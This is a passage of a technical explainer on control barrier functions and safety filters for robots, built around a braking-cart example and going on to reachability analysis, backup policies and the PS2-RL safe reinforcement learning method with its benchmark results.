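Brunke and colleagues suggest three repairs. The engineer can bias the filter towards a backup policy near the problem states. The engineer can instead shift or rotate the ellipse until the line passes through states where the unfiltered policy is harmless, but must then prove the new barrier valid. The third option is to replace the ellipse with several straight-edged barriers, but this works only for convex sets. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) also uses several barriers and derives how short the time step must be.

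### The cart with a high-order barrier

Take $h = p$ and linear rate functions with constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The chain is then

$$\psi_1 = v + \gamma_1 p, \qquad \psi_2 = a + (\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,v + \gamma_1\gamma_2\,p.$$

The certified set is $p \ge 0$ and $v \ge -\gamma_1 p$, so the cart may approach the wall at a speed of at most $\gamma_1 p$. The filter enforces $\psi_2 \ge 0$, or

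$$a \ge -(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,v - \gamma_1\gamma_2\,p.$$

At a given distance, the required braking is greatest at the highest permitted speed. Substituting $v = -\gamma_1 p$ gives

$$(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,\gamma_1 p - \gamma_1\gamma_2\,p = \gamma_1^2\,p.$$

The brakes deliver at most 1, so the barrier is valid only up to $p = 1/\gamma_1^2$. The table shows what this means for the cart, using figures derived from its equations of motion rather than taken from a published paper.

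| $\gamma_1$ | Valid up to | Highest permitted speed at $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m/s |
| 0.5 | 4 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.316 | 10 m | 0.316 m/s |
| 0.1 | 100 m | 0.1 m/s |

Physics allows 1.414 metres per second at $p = 1$. An engineer who wants the barrier to work on a ten-metre track has to accept less than a quarter of that. The cart also becomes slow overall. At its permitted speed it takes at least 14.6 seconds to get from ten metres to ten centimetres, whereas a cart that brakes fully from ten metres out covers the same stretch in 4.0 seconds. (The next section gives the tracking error of a high-order barrier on a quadrotor.)

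If the engineer still uses $\gamma_1 = 1$ on the long track, the filter can fail in two ways. At $(1.5, -1.5)$ the cart could stop within 1.125 metres, but the condition requires a deceleration of 1.5, which is more than the cart can produce, so the filter has no solution. At $(3, -3)$, which also satisfies $v \ge -\gamma_1 p$, the cart needs 4.5 metres to stop and will hit the wall whatever the filter does.

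Another remedy, which Kim lists among the ways to make a candidate valid, is to limit the speed. The worst braking requirement $\gamma_1^2 p$ equals $\gamma_1 |v|$, so $\gamma_1 = 1$ is valid at any distance if the cart never exceeds 1 metre per second. The cart is then slow far from the wall instead of near it.

The constant $\gamma_2$ determines how early the filter intervenes, but does not affect the certified set or the worst requirement. At $(10, -2)$ with $\gamma_1 = 0.316$, the cart has to brake at 0.265 if $\gamma_2$ is also 0.316, but can take any action if $\gamma_2 = 2$.

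The starting state also restricts the rates. Xu and Alrifaee show that it is enough for each rate, except the last, to be at least the initial ratio $-h^{(i)}/h^{(i-1)}$ of successive derivatives. For the cart, this means $\gamma_1 \ge |v|/p$, which is also a necessary condition here. A start at $(1, -1.2)$ needs $\gamma_1 \ge 1.2$, but at a rate of 1.2 the barrier is valid only up to 0.69 metres. So no linear rate can certify this state, even though the cart could stop with 0.28 metres to spare. Linear rates can certify only states with $v^2 \le p$, the same states as the cautious barrier $p - v^2$ from the first section.

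A nonlinear rate function avoids this. With $\alpha_1(p) = \sqrt{2p}$, the certified set becomes $v \ge -\sqrt{2p}$, which is the stopping-distance set, and the worst requirement is exactly 1 at every distance. But the square root has infinite slope at the wall ($p = 0$), and Xiao and Belta's definition requires differentiable rate functions, so their theorem doesn't apply there. An engineer who knows to pick this function has, in effect, already worked out the stopping distance. Xiao and Belta tried square-root, linear and quadratic functions on a cruise-control problem and found that the results depended heavily on the choice.

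### Tuning the rates on harder problems

The cart's trade-off has a simple formula, but few machines are as simple as the cart. Kim simulated a robot with inertia that had to cross a ten-by-ten-metre area with ten round obstacles. The robot could accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared, and Kim set both rates of its high-order barrier to the same value. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision, for three of the five speed limits he tested.

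| Both rates | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

Raising the setting from 2 to 3 increased collisions from none to a third of trials. The filter rarely reported a problem. At a rate of 5 and a top speed of 3 metres per second, it failed to find a solution in 2% of trials, while 82% ended in a collision, so an engineer who watched only for solver errors would have missed nearly all of the failures. Kim adds that the absence of collisions at some settings doesn't prove those settings valid.

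A barrier with a margin for disturbances has even more parameters to tune. In *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026) study barriers where a tuning function $\varepsilon$ sets this margin, with a smaller $\varepsilon$ giving a larger margin. They report that earlier designers of such barriers chose the parameters by trial and error and validated them only in specific scenarios. In their simulated example with an actuator limit of 15, some tunings produced commands beyond the limit.

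Their remedy is a formula for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that the actuators can support at each state. In the notation of the previous section, where $\dot h = c + g\cdot a$, it reads

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\|g\|^2}{c + \alpha(h) + \max_a\, g\cdot a},$$

with the maximum over the actions the machine can take. If the denominator is negative, no tuning helps. For the approaching cart with the stopping-distance barrier, the denominator is just $\alpha(h)$, so the bound goes to infinity at the boundary. This barrier already uses all of the braking there, and nothing remains for disturbances. For barriers that do leave something in reserve, Li and colleagues choose the parameters offline with a linear program. It checks a finite sample of states, spaced so that the result holds for the whole certified set.

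Other researchers automate the tuning. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) adapts the rate functions while the machine runs. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) treats the choice of parameters as a black-box search problem. It also notes that researchers rarely study how these parameters affect performance, and that the effect can differ significantly between scenarios.

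### Showing that an action always exists

Kim's main complaint is that many designers never prove that their candidate $h$ is a control barrier function. Under the standard theorem, a suitable controller keeps the machine in the certified set if $h$ is such a function, so citing the theorem for an unproven candidate assumes what needed proving. Kim reduces this reasoning to a deliberately empty theorem: if a controller exists that keeps the system safe, then the system is safe under that controller. By this standard, even a cart that touches the wall while moving towards it at the speed of light counts as safe.

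He describes a typical flawed argument in which an author states results for a general machine, proposes the distance to an obstacle as the barrier, builds a filter from it and declares the machine safe. But the robot in the experiments is a single integrator, which can stop instantly. Researchers often model robot arms the same way, leaving out inertia, because a fast inner controller tracks the commanded joint speeds.

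Kim's simulations suggest that such demonstrations show little when the robot has no inertia, because a crude rule can then do as well as a valid barrier. On a three-joint arm without inertia, neither the crude rule that had protected his point robot nor a barrier filter led to any collisions. When he gave the point robot inertia, so that it had to brake, the crude rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials.

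Kim doesn't count how many published papers make this mistake, but Freire and Nicotra (2025) report in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* that practitioners often use candidates because they are easier to design and perform well with tuning and slack variables. They call the systematic design of valid barriers an open problem. A tuned candidate can be good engineering, but Kim objects to calling it a guarantee. He asks authors to name the certified set and the range of states their claim covers, to label candidates as candidates, and to check that an action exists within the machine's real limits.

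This check is easy at a single state. The condition is usually linear in the action, so if each action component has its own limits, the engineer only has to set each one to the limit that raises $h$ faster. But the check has to succeed at every certified state, which is harder to establish. For the cart, one line of algebra was enough, because there are two state variables and the worst speed at each distance was obvious. A walking robot has dozens of state variables and no obvious worst case.

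### Several constraints at once

Suppose the cart carries an open tank that spills if it brakes harder than 0.8. At $(2, -2)$ the stopping-distance barrier requires braking at 1. The cart can obey either rule alone, but not both. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) warns that a state constraint and an action constraint can conflict in this way. To fix this, the engineer has to change $h$ to use a stopping distance of $v^2/1.6$.

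Some combinations of barriers never conflict. If there is a second wall at $p = L$, high-order barriers with the same rates for both walls allow accelerations between $-(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)v - \gamma_1\gamma_2 p$ and $-(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)v + \gamma_1\gamma_2(L-p)$. This range always has width $\gamma_1\gamma_2 L$, so some acceleration always satisfies both conditions. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves a general version for upper and lower limits on several quantities. The proof assumes that each limit's action coefficients are independent of the others' and that the machine can produce actions of any size.

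*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for a machine with linear dynamics that has to stay outside an ellipsoid. The test is a linear matrix inequality, a condition that standard software can check. But it again assumes unlimited actions, and it covers only one ellipsoid at a time, so passing it for each of several obstacles doesn't show that the machine can avoid all of them together.

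### How the number of parameters grows

A high-order barrier needs one rate function per level of the chain for every constraint. *TTCBF* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) counts the tuning parameters for a robot driving along a circular corridor with 16 obstacles. The obstacles and the two corridor walls give 18 constraints of relative degree two. The paper compares three *adaptive* methods, which adjust the barrier's rates during the drive.

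| Method | Parameters per constraint, relative degree $r$ | Corridor ($r = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive TTCBF (theirs) | 1 | 18 |
| PACBF | $4(r-1)$ | 72 |
| RACBF | $2r + 3$ | 126 |

The comparison doesn't include the plain high-order barrier, which would have 36 parameters with one constant per rate function. At a relative degree of six, each constraint would need 6 parameters with the plain method, 15 with RACBF and 20 with PACBF. An adaptive method can have more parameters to tune than the barrier it adapts, because the engineer has to weight each adjustment against the other goals.

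These counts probably overstate the work, because they assume a separate value for every constraint, and engineers can reuse one value for many. Xu and Alrifaee, for example, list a single weight, 500, for the adaptive gains in their method. No known measurement shows how many hours designers spend on each parameter. Xu and Alrifaee say only that they tuned PACBF extensively to get its best performance.

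Their method saves parameters by looking ahead. With relative degree $r$, an action first affects $h$ after $r$ time steps. The *truncated Taylor control barrier function* (TTCBF) therefore predicts $h$ that many steps ahead, with a Taylor series that stops at the first term containing the action, and compares the prediction with the present value. For the cart with steps of length $\Delta t$, the condition is

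$$p + 2\Delta t\, v + 2\Delta t^2\, a \ge (1-\lambda)\,p,$$

where the left side is the predicted position after two steps and $\lambda$ is the only parameter. The full condition also subtracts a worst-case error for the terms that the series leaves out. In the adaptive version, the filter picks the rate afresh at every step, and the engineer sets only the weight of this choice.

In the corridor, the robot avoided every collision with all three methods. It stayed closest to the centre line with the adaptive TTCBF, with an average error of 0.76 metres, compared with 0.79 for RACBF and 0.95 for PACBF.

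The method requires the first $r$ values of $h$ to be non-negative already, because no action can influence them. The action's coefficient can also become tiny. In Xu and Alrifaee's test with three masses and springs, where $r = 6$ and the steps last 0.01 seconds, the coefficient contains the factor $0.06^6/720$, or about $6 \times 10^{-11}$. They warn that such small coefficients can cause numerical trouble and suggest looking further ahead, but haven't yet analysed that variant.

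A candidate with fewer parameters can still be invalid. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cart's condition at $(3, -3)$ is $a \ge 0$ before the error term. The filter would let the cart coast at a point where it can no longer stop in time. Like Xiao and Belta's theorem, the one behind this method assumes that an admissible action exists at every step, which the engineer still has to prove.

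### What a change of robot, obstacle or task requires

How much of a design still works after a change depends on the type of barrier. The table compares the stopping-distance barrier with the linear high-order barrier for a ten-metre track.

| Change | Stopping-distance barrier | High-order barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Braking strength halves | Replace $v^2/2$ with $v^2$ | Lower $\gamma_1$ from 0.316 to 0.224 |
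| Track grows to 40 m | None | Lower $\gamma_1$ to 0.158 |
| Wall approaches at 0.5 m/s | Replace $v$ with $v - 0.5$ | Replace $v$ with $v - 0.5$ |
| New reward, same cart and track | None | None for safety, perhaps a new $\gamma_2$ for speed |

On the cart, each repair takes a minute. The danger is missing one, because the old barrier keeps running without raising an error. If the wall starts to move and the engineer doesn't update the barrier, the filter still treats $(3, -2)$ as safe with a metre to spare. But the cart now approaches the wall at 2.5 metres per second and needs 3.125 metres to match the wall's motion, which is more than the 3 metres it has.

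A barrier that keeps one robot from hitting another depends on both robots' braking strengths. For example, two carts driving towards each other with closing speed $w$ and braking strengths $b_1$ and $b_2$ need a gap of at least $w^2/(2(b_1+b_2))$ to avoid colliding. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) designed barriers for groups of robots with different acceleration limits. They also let robots estimate the parameters of neighbours whose dynamics they didn't know, and tested the barriers on a Magellan Pro robot and three smaller Khepera III robots.

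When an engineer adds an obstacle of a familiar shape, they can copy the old formula and change the coordinates, but they have to prove again that all the constraints are compatible. If the barrier uses squared distances, the same rate $\gamma$ also has a different effect for obstacles of different sizes. Suppose a robot without inertia is one metre from touching an obstacle, and $d$ is the distance between their centres. If their combined radius is 3 metres, the barrier $d^2 - 3^2$ permits an approach speed of $0.875\gamma$. If the combined radius is half a metre, the limit falls to $0.667\gamma$.

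### Where hand design is enough

For simple geometry, a handmade barrier is hard to improve on. Deriving the stopping-distance barrier takes a few lines of school physics. Its value is a distance in metres, so a technician can check it with a tape measure without knowing anything about barrier functions. It also makes full use of the brakes, which no linear high-order barrier does.

The Robotarium is a testbed where outside researchers run their own programs on a swarm of small robots. Its operators can't know in advance what a visitor's program will do. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes how they require a minimum distance between every pair of robots and filter each user's commands to maintain it. The same simple barrier therefore serves every experiment.

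*Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019) gives the geometry of a later version. Each robot is a circle, and its position is a point slightly ahead of the wheel axle, chosen to coincide with the robot's centre. The commands are wheel speeds, so the designers could account for the motors' limits directly.

In this model the robots are what Kim calls passively safe, so the Robotarium is weak evidence for barriers on heavier machines, though the barrier is just as useful to the people who run the testbed. Outside such settings a handcrafted barrier can fail, as one did in Luo and Ma's tests of CRABS.

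## Computing a barrier when the dynamics are known

An engineer who knows a machine's equations of motion can leave much of the search for $h$ to a computer. Sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial $h$ and an algebraic proof that it is valid. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible certified set on a grid of states. With a backup control barrier function, a program computes the value of $h$ at each state by simulating an emergency manoeuvre, so no formula for $h$ is needed. The three methods differ mainly in how many state variables they can handle and how much of the safe region they certify.

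### Searching for a polynomial with a proof

Telling whether a polynomial ever becomes negative is hard in general, but easy if the polynomial is written as a sum of squares. For example, $p^2 - 2pv + 2v^2$ equals $(p-v)^2 + v^2$, so it can't be negative.

A computer can find such a decomposition by writing the polynomial as $z^\top Q z$, where $z$ is a list of monomials and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. In the example, $z = (p, v)$ and

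$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such $Q$ is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that $z^\top Q z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations for the entries of $Q$. Finding a positive semidefinite $Q$ that satisfies these equations is a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem that standard software solves.

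To turn the barrier condition into such a program, let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin that is non-negative exactly at the allowed states. For the cart, $\ell = p$. Fix a polynomial controller, and suppose the dynamics are polynomial too. The requirements on $h$ only have to hold where $h \ge 0$, so the program multiplies $h$ by helper polynomials $s_1$ and $s_2$, which must themselves be sums of squares, and requires that

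$$\ell - s_1 h \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot h + \gamma h - s_2 h$$

are sums of squares. Wherever $h \ge 0$, the first expression gives $\ell \ge s_1 h \ge 0$, so every certified state is allowed. The second gives $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, which is the barrier condition. Similar expressions keep the controller within the action limits.

The cart has a short proof of this kind, using $h = p - v^2/2$ at all velocities and the controller $a = 1$. With $s_1 = 1$, the first expression is $p - h = v^2/2$, a square. Since $\dot h = v - va = 0$, setting $s_2 = \gamma$ makes the second expression zero, which is also a sum of squares. But this $h$ doesn't certify $(1, 2)$, where the cart is moving away from the wall and is in no danger. The stopping-distance barrier certifies that state because it has a separate formula for $v \ge 0$, and no single polynomial equals both formulas.

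### Why the joint search is not convex

In practice, the engineer has neither $h$ nor the controller, so the program must find both. The barrier condition then contains products of unknowns, because $\dot h$ multiplies the coefficients of $h$ by those of the controller, and $s_2 h$ is also a product of unknowns. The problem is not convex even for the cart, because the average of two solutions may not be a solution. The barrier $p - v^2/2$ works with a controller of $a = 1$, and the barrier $p - v^2$ works with $a = 0.5$. Averaging them gives $p - 0.75v^2$ and $a = 0.75$, so $\dot h = -0.125\,v$. This pair is invalid because $h$ falls even at the boundary when the cart moves away from the wall.

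The usual workaround is to alternate between solving for the barrier $h$ and solving for the helper polynomials. In *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022), the algorithm holds $h$ fixed and solves for the helper polynomials, then holds those fixed and solves for a better $h$. Each step is a semidefinite program. The algorithm measures progress by the size of an ellipsoid that fits inside the certified set, and it stops when the ellipsoid hardly grows. Alternatively, the engineer can list states that the set ought to contain, and the algorithm raises the smallest value of $h$ at those states. Alternation needs a valid barrier to start from and can stop at a certified set much smaller than the best one.

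*SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) also uses alternation to search for several barriers and a Lyapunov function, which proves that the machine settles at its goal. One controller has to satisfy the conditions for all of them, which removes the danger, described in the previous section, that no action satisfies every barrier even though each is valid on its own. The method requires an explicit polynomial controller. *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls this requirement sufficient but unnecessary for a barrier and lists newer methods that drop it.

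### How the polynomial search grows

With $n$ state variables and polynomials of degree $2d$, $z$ contains every monomial up to degree $d$, so $Q$ has $\binom{n+d}{d}$ rows.

| State variables | Rows of $Q$ at degree 4 | Rows of $Q$ at degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 21 | 126 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 231 | 10,626 |

A symmetric matrix with 1,001 rows has about half a million separate entries, and the solver must handle one such matrix for every condition. For a fixed degree, the size grows polynomially with $n$, but *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* warns that the programs still become intractable in practice.

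A low-degree polynomial keeps the program small but restricts the shape of the certified set. A failed search doesn't prove that the machine has no barrier, because a polynomial of higher degree might have worked, and some polynomials are non-negative without being sums of squares.

### Computing the largest certified set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability involves no choice of a formula for $h$. It computes, for every state, the best safety margin that any policy could maintain:

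$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(x_\pi(t)),$$

where $x_\pi(t)$ is the state after $t$ seconds under the policy $\pi$. If $V(x) < 0$, every policy eventually reaches a forbidden state. The set $V \ge 0$ therefore contains all allowed states except the irrecoverable ones, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) calls it the maximal safe set for this reason.

For the cart, full braking is the best policy whenever the cart approaches the wall, so $V$ is exactly the stopping-distance barrier. For most machines, nobody can write $V$ down, and a program has to compute it on a grid of states. It starts with $V_0 = \ell$ and repeats the update

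$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\{\ell(x),\; \max_a V_k(x')\},$$

where $x'$ is the state one time step after taking action $a$ in $x$. The first sweep gives a negative value to states that are one step from an unavoidable violation, the next sweep to states two steps away, and so on until the values settle. In continuous time, the update becomes a partial differential equation with an extra minimum, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality:

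$$\min\left\{\ell(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \nabla V \cdot f(x,a)\right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x),$$

where $f(x,a)$ is the rate of change of the state and $T$ is how far ahead the computation looks.

The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) stresses that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 values. Five variables need ten billion, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ten variables need $10^{20}$ values, or 400 million terabytes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* solves a five-variable example on a grid, but this is infeasible for systems with many more variables without simplification.

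The grid solution also covers only one arrangement of obstacles, because $\ell$ encodes where they are, so a robot that encounters a new obstacle needs a new computation. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) concludes that engineers generally reserve the grid method for offline analysis. *DeepReach*, which *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on, replaces the grid with a neural network for machines with many state variables. The network only approximates $V$, so someone must check the result.

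Even with an exact $V$, an agent can't just follow the policy that maximises it. On the cart, that policy brakes fully during every approach. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) identifies this restrictive behaviour as an obstacle to using reachability while a machine runs. It proposes a modified value function that works in an ordinary barrier filter and still certifies the largest safe set, even under worst-case disturbances. The computation needed to find this function still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

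### Simulating a backup policy

The grid is necessary because $V$ takes a maximum over all policies. If the engineer fixes one policy instead, a single simulation from the current state gives the margin. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues' backup control barrier functions work this way. The engineer supplies a backup policy, a horizon $T$ and a *base region*, which is a small set of allowed states where a known controller can keep the machine forever. Let $\phi(x,t)$ be the state after $t$ seconds of the backup policy, and let $\ell_B$ be a margin that is non-negative inside the base region. The barrier is

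$$h(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0 \le t \le T} \ell(\phi(x,t)),\;\; \ell_B(\phi(x,T))\right\}.$$

The barrier's value at a state is the smaller of the lowest safety margin during the backup manoeuvre and the margin inside the base region at the end. A state is certified if the backup policy takes the machine from there into the base region within the horizon without breaking the safety rule on the way.

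On the cart, the backup policy is to brake fully until the cart stops and then do nothing. The base region contains the states with $p \ge 0$ and $v \ge 0$, where doing nothing is safe, and $p$ can serve as the margin there. From $(1, -1)$, the position after $t$ seconds of braking is $1 - t + t^2/2$. It reaches its minimum of 0.5 after one second, when the cart stops. Both parts of the formula then give 0.5, the same value as the stopping-distance barrier. (For the filter, the engineer would pick a smoother terminal margin. This can change the value of $h$ but not the certified set, provided it describes the same base region.)

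A weaker backup policy gives a smaller set. If the cart brakes at half strength, simulation recovers the cautious barrier $p - v^2$ from the first section. A short horizon also shrinks the set. With $T = 1$, the cart can't stop from 2 metres per second within the horizon, so $(3, -2)$ is not certified, although braking would leave a metre to spare. The same state is certified with $T = 2$.

The filter doesn't differentiate the minimum, which has kinks. Instead, it imposes one condition for each instant of the simulated manoeuvre and another for its end. If the cart takes action $a$ now instead of braking fully, the predicted position $t$ seconds ahead changes at the rate $(a-1)t$, so the condition is

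$$(a - 1)\,t + \alpha(p + vt + t^2/2) \ge 0.$$

At $(1, -1)$ with $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition is strictest at $t = 1$, where it becomes $a \ge 0.5$. The filter built on the stopping-distance formula gave the same bound.

The construction also respects action limits. At $a = 1$ the first term of this condition vanishes, so full braking satisfies the condition at every certified state. For any machine, the simulation uses only actions that the machine can perform, and Chen and colleagues proved that the backup policy's own action always satisfies all the conditions, so the filter always has a solution. Although $\ell = p$ has relative degree two, the action appears after a single differentiation because the present acceleration affects future positions. The engineer therefore doesn't need the chain of functions behind a high-order barrier.

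Researchers have also combined several backup policies, such as braking and swerving for a car. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies a state if at least one policy in a list works from there, and adds a learned policy to the list. It replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, which it evaluates at sampled times. Freire and Nicotra use a family of backup policies, one for each point where the machine can come to rest. Their filter chooses the action and moves the target resting point, so the machine isn't bound to a single base region. They demonstrate this on an inverted pendulum on a cart. The engineer has to know the machine's resting points and design a controller that stabilises each one.

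For a machine with up to about five state variables and fixed surroundings, the grid is the best choice because it gives the largest safe set, against which other barriers can be compared. Sum-of-squares programming suits somewhat larger machines with polynomial dynamics, especially if others must be able to check the certificate without running a simulation. Beyond these cases, a backup policy is usually the practical option, provided the filter is fast enough to simulate the manoeuvre at every control step.

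### Training the backup policy

Hand-designed backup policies often recover from only a small part of the region where recovery is possible. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the backup policy with reinforcement learning instead. Their method, PS2-RL, then freezes that policy and uses it in a filter while a second policy learns the task.

It starts from a base region around an equilibrium, a state that the machine can hold with a constant action, such as hovering. Near this state the dynamics are almost linear, and standard formulas give a linear controller and an ellipsoid that the machine never leaves under that controller. The ellipsoid has to be small enough that it contains only allowed states, the controller stays within the action limits, and the neglected nonlinear terms can't push the machine out. Yun and colleagues prove that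 such an ellipsoid exists if a linear controller can stabilise the machine near the equilibrium. For their two test machines, they check the action limits and the allowed states but give no numerical bound for the nonlinear terms.

Outside the base region, a learned *recovery policy* takes over. During its training, an episode ends when the machine enters the base region or a forbidden state. The value of an episode is $\beta^N$ if the machine reaches the base region safely after $N$ steps, with $\beta$ slightly below 1, and zero otherwise. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $\beta = 0.92$, stopping the cart from $(1, -1)$ takes ten steps at full braking, for a value of 0.43, and twenty steps at half braking, for a value of 0.19. The policy therefore learns to recover as fast as it safely can, which lets it recover from more states within the horizon.

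Nobody has to verify the recovery policy. A state is certified only if the simulated recovery from that state succeeds, so a badly trained policy shrinks the certified set but doesn't make the filter unsafe.

In the second phase, a safety filter called the *control-invariant layer* corrects the task policy's actions so that they satisfy the backup conditions. The learning algorithm differentiates through this filter, as in Emam and colleagues' method, and stores only the corrected actions.

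### What the theorem assumes

Yun and colleagues prove that the task policy with the layer keeps the machine in the allowed states forever, whatever the policy proposes. Even an untrained policy is safe. The proof assumes that

- the model is exact, without random disturbances, and its rate of change is linear in the action;
- the base region and its controller are valid;
- every episode starts in a certified state.

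The layer's program checks the backup conditions at only a finite number of instants in the simulated manoeuvre. The guarantee extends to the times between them if the dynamics are regular enough and the controller runs fast enough.

The guarantee doesn't cover the first phase of training, when the recovery policy is learning and can enter forbidden states, so this phase should be run in a simulator. In the quadrotor experiment, the task policy also started from a tracking policy trained without any safety mechanism. The theorem applies from the first step of the second phase, but the safety rates that Yun and colleagues report come from test episodes after training.

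They prove that an ideal optimiser would find the best policy among those that the given backup policy certifies. If the best safe policy overall is outside this class, the optimiser will not find it, so a small certified set can reduce reward.

### Two tasks that tempt the policy to break the rule

The first test machine is a unicycle, a simple vehicle model whose state consists of lateral position, speed and heading. It must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. The task rewards following a sine wave that swings 2.5 metres to each side, so perfect tracking would break the 1.8-metre limit. Each episode lasts 20 seconds with 20 decisions per second, and the simulated recovery may take one second.

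The other is a quadrotor with ten state variables describing its position, velocity and orientation. It has to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres in about 2.1 seconds and flip over completely on the way. The quadrotor must not cross a ceiling at 3 metres, but the top of the loop is half a metre above that ceiling. The controller sets thrust and three rotation rates 50 times a second, and the recovery may take two seconds.

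Yun and colleagues trained every method with ten random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. Three groups of baselines appear in the table:

- Four have no filter. Two subtract a penalty of 1 or 1,000 for every step in a forbidden state, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. The others are a Lagrangian version of SAC and CPO.
- CBF-RL keeps its filter during the test, with a sum-of-squares barrier for the unicycle and a high-order barrier for the quadrotor.
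- Model predictive shielding (MPS) also simulates a learned recovery policy, but it trains the task policy without the shield and switches to recovery when a proposed action would make recovery impossible.

PS2-RL appears in two versions, one with a hand-designed backup policy and one with the learned policy. The errors are root-mean-square distances from the reference, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

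| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: lateral error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL with filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
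| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

No safe policy can have a lateral error below about 0.35 metres, the error of a vehicle that follows the sine wave perfectly inside the lane and rides along the edge where the wave goes outside it. PS2-RL with the learned backup comes fairly close to this. A vehicle that never left the centre line would have an error of 1.77 metres, almost the same as CBF-RL's. Yun and colleagues attribute CBF-RL's result to its sum-of-squares barrier, which certifies too little of the lane to be useful for this task.

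The learned backup improved lateral tracking but increased speed error. The unicycle's speed error was 0.80 metres per second with the learned backup, 0.43 with the hand-designed backup and 0.48 with MPS. This is a sensible trade under the reward, which weights squared lateral error about 19 times as heavily.

On the quadrotor, PS2-RL beat every other method on position, velocity and orientation. CBF-RL's position error of 3.71 metres is more than twice the radius of the loop. Thrust appears in the second derivative of CBF-RL's high-order barrier, but the rotation rates appear only in a higher derivative, so its filter can adjust only thrust. A quadrotor that is upside down under a ceiling needs to rotate before thrust can help. The comparison is therefore better evidence about high-order barriers on the quadrotor than about CBF-RL as a training method, which could be used with a better barrier.

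The safety columns don't show whether a method guarantees safety or just happened to stay safe in the tests. SAC with the large penalty had no violations in 10,000 unicycle episodes, although nothing prevented them. On the quadrotor, the same approach broke the rule in about one episode in a thousand, by at most 4 millimetres. All the quadrotor episodes started within 10 centimetres of the same point along each axis, so they tested only a small part of the certified set. The theorem is therefore the reason to believe PS2-RL is safe, and the experiments mainly show that its safety guarantee reduces performance very little.

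### How much the learned backup certifies

For the unicycle, Yun and colleagues simulated recovery from almost five million grid states. The hand-designed backup recovered from 22.7% of those outside the base region, and the learned one from 32.6%. Some of these states are irrecoverable, so neither figure could reach 100%. They also trained a recovery policy with a longer, three-second horizon and compared it with a Hamilton-Jacobi grid solution. At a speed of 5 metres per second, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest possible one. This is strong evidence for one speed in a three-variable system, but the policy in the tracking test used the shorter horizon.

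The quadrotor has no such benchmark, because a grid over ten variables is too large. Yun and colleagues sampled states relevant to the loop, mostly from flights of a policy trained without safety. The share of sampled states that were recoverable rose from 60% to 84%. Near the ceiling, where the loop puts the quadrotor in most danger, it rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. These percentages apply only to the sample, not to the certified set as a whole.

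### Removing the layer

Yun and colleagues also tested the best quadrotor policy without the control-invariant layer. It crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 metres at the highest point. The policy had learned to rely on the layer, as Yang and colleagues' filter-only policy had relied on its filter in the navigation task. PS2-RL therefore has to keep the layer after training.

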